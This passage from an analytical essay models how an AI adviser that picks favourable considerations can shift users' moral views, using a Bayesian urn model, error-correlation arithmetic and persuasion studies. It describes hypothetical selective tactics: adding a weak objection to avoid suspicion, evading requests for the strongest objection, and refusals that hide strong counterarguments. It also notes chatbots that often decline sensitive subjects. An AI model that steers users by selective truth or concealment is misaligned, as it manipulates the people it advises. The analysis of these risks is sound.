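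Senders in disclosure experiments have an obvious goal, but a chatbot's leaning may come from its training and be unknown even to the company that runs it. In the model, not knowing the leaning matters less than one might expect, because even slight suspicion corrects much of the error for a listener who acts on it. A listener who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the adviser favours the view and has picked the best three of 50 considerations, and otherwise expects three at random, should end up at 0.67. Three such favourable considerations would rarely turn up together by chance, so hearing them suggests selection. An adviser could avoid arousing suspicion by adding a weak objection or two.

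The last reason concerns groups. If a thousand people take advice from a thousand friends, some friends lean one way and some the other, and many of the errors cancel out when the group votes or talks things over. If everyone uses the same adviser, they don't. Suppose each person's error has a typical size of 20 points, and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*. The typical error of the average view among *n* people is

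20 × √(*r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*).

With 10,000 people and no correlation, this is 0.2 points. A correlation of only 0.25 raises it to 10 points, and adding more people then barely reduces it.

Nine teaching assistants taught the meat classes, and the share of students who afterwards agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27 per cent in one assistant's classes to 59 per cent in another's. Some of this spread was chance, but if either of those assistants had taught every class, the result for the whole university could have been far from 43 per cent.

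Teng and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT alone has 900 million weekly users. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies that build such systems could tilt public arguments by deciding which positions their models will argue for, and that giving everybody equal access would not prevent this. People in one country often share newspapers, schools and churches, so human advice isn't independent either. But a few AI systems could replace many of these sources at once, across countries that used to disagree with each other.

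### Reasons to expect smaller effects

The undecided listener in the example is easy to sway. The next table shows where a naive listener would end up after three considerations if she started out more doubtful or if the considerations were weaker.

| How much likelier each consideration is if the view is right | Starting at 0.50 | Starting at 0.05 | Starting at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
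| 2 times | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 times | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

A firm conviction protects well against weak considerations but not against several strong ones. Real convictions may resist better than the table suggests, because people can reject a consideration outright instead of adding it to the rest. The students who became no more willing to give up luxuries may be an example. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, though, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders. But debaters had picked those policies because they expected to argue for them well, and most people probably hold views about a policy less firmly than views about torture.

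People may also be less wary of selective advice when it supports their convictions. Hagenbach and Saucet found that people were less skeptical of vague messages about their own intelligence when skepticism would have been painful. If the same is true of moral views, an adviser that picks considerations in favour of what a person already believes would meet little resistance, and would make existing views more extreme without changing which side people take.

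Listeners can also judge an argument on its merits, which they can't do with a coloured ball. Absurd reasons backfired in Landes and colleagues' experiment, so people were at least reading them. But people seem to check little else. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. An adviser that says only true things gives people no false claims to notice.

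Other sources help more. In the urn model, if the view is wrong, a naive listener needs on average eight or nine randomly picked considerations to cancel three selected ones and return to 0.50. Someone who reads widely and talks to friends will come across that many before long. This may be part of why the effects fade over several months, though people also forget. Other sources protect her less if they aren't independent, for example if her friends have talked to the same adviser or an AI system wrote much of what she reads.

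### Asking for the other side

Unlike a newspaper reader, someone talking to a chatbot can ask it what it left out. Andreas Ostermaier, who worked with Krügel on the 2023 ChatGPT experiment, told the University of Southern Denmark (2023) that people who have heard the pros from ChatGPT should ask it for the cons, check with another bot and perhaps talk to other people. This was practical advice rather than an experimental result.

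The advice makes particular sense when the adviser won't say anything false. Suppose the listener in the example asks for the three strongest considerations against the view. If the adviser answers truthfully, the two lists will nearly always cancel out, as they did with two rival senders, and the naive listener's belief will fall from 0.99 to the correct 0.50.

She would learn much more by asking how many strong considerations the whole pool contains on each side. If the view is wrong, about five of the 50 considerations strongly favour it and 22 or 23 count strongly against it, and if it is right, the numbers are reversed. A truthful answer would therefore nearly settle whether the view is right. Moral considerations are harder to count than balls, since one argument can easily be split into three, but she could still ask what most people conclude after studying the question, or what would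 change the adviser's mind.

A selective adviser can avoid giving the strongest objection without lying. If a user asks for it, the adviser might reply, "Some people worry about the cost", without claiming that this is the strongest. The user would have to notice that it had answered a different question and ask, "Is that the strongest objection you know of?" The adviser must then say no, decline to answer, or give a better objection. But if its training has biased its judgement, it may wrongly believe that the answer is yes and say so, and a rule against false statements doesn't protect the user from that honest mistake.

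If it declines, selection has turned into concealment, and she can at least see that something is missing. How much she should infer depends on how often the adviser declines for other reasons. Suppose half of all moral views face a strong objection, and the adviser refuses to discuss the opposing case whenever one exists. If it also refuses a fifth of the time when there is none, a refusal means that a strong objection exists with probability

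0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.83.

If it refuses four-fifths of the time when there is none, perhaps because its developer has told it to avoid controversy, the figure is only 0.56. Refusals are hard to interpret when a chatbot often declines to discuss sensitive subjects, just as investors can't infer much from a manager's silence when managers often have no news. Even when silence clearly meant bad news, many people in the laboratory underestimated how bad it was.

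The listener also has to think of asking for the other side. In the live conversations that Teng and colleagues and Hackenburg and colleagues studied, people could have asked for it, but the chatbots still shifted their views. Enke's participants neglected the missing numbers largely because the numbers never came to mind, and someone who doesn't notice a gap won't ask about it. A reminder helped many of them, so a standing prompt to request the opposing case might help here. A chatbot could also offer that case unasked, but then its builder would decide whether the listener hears it.
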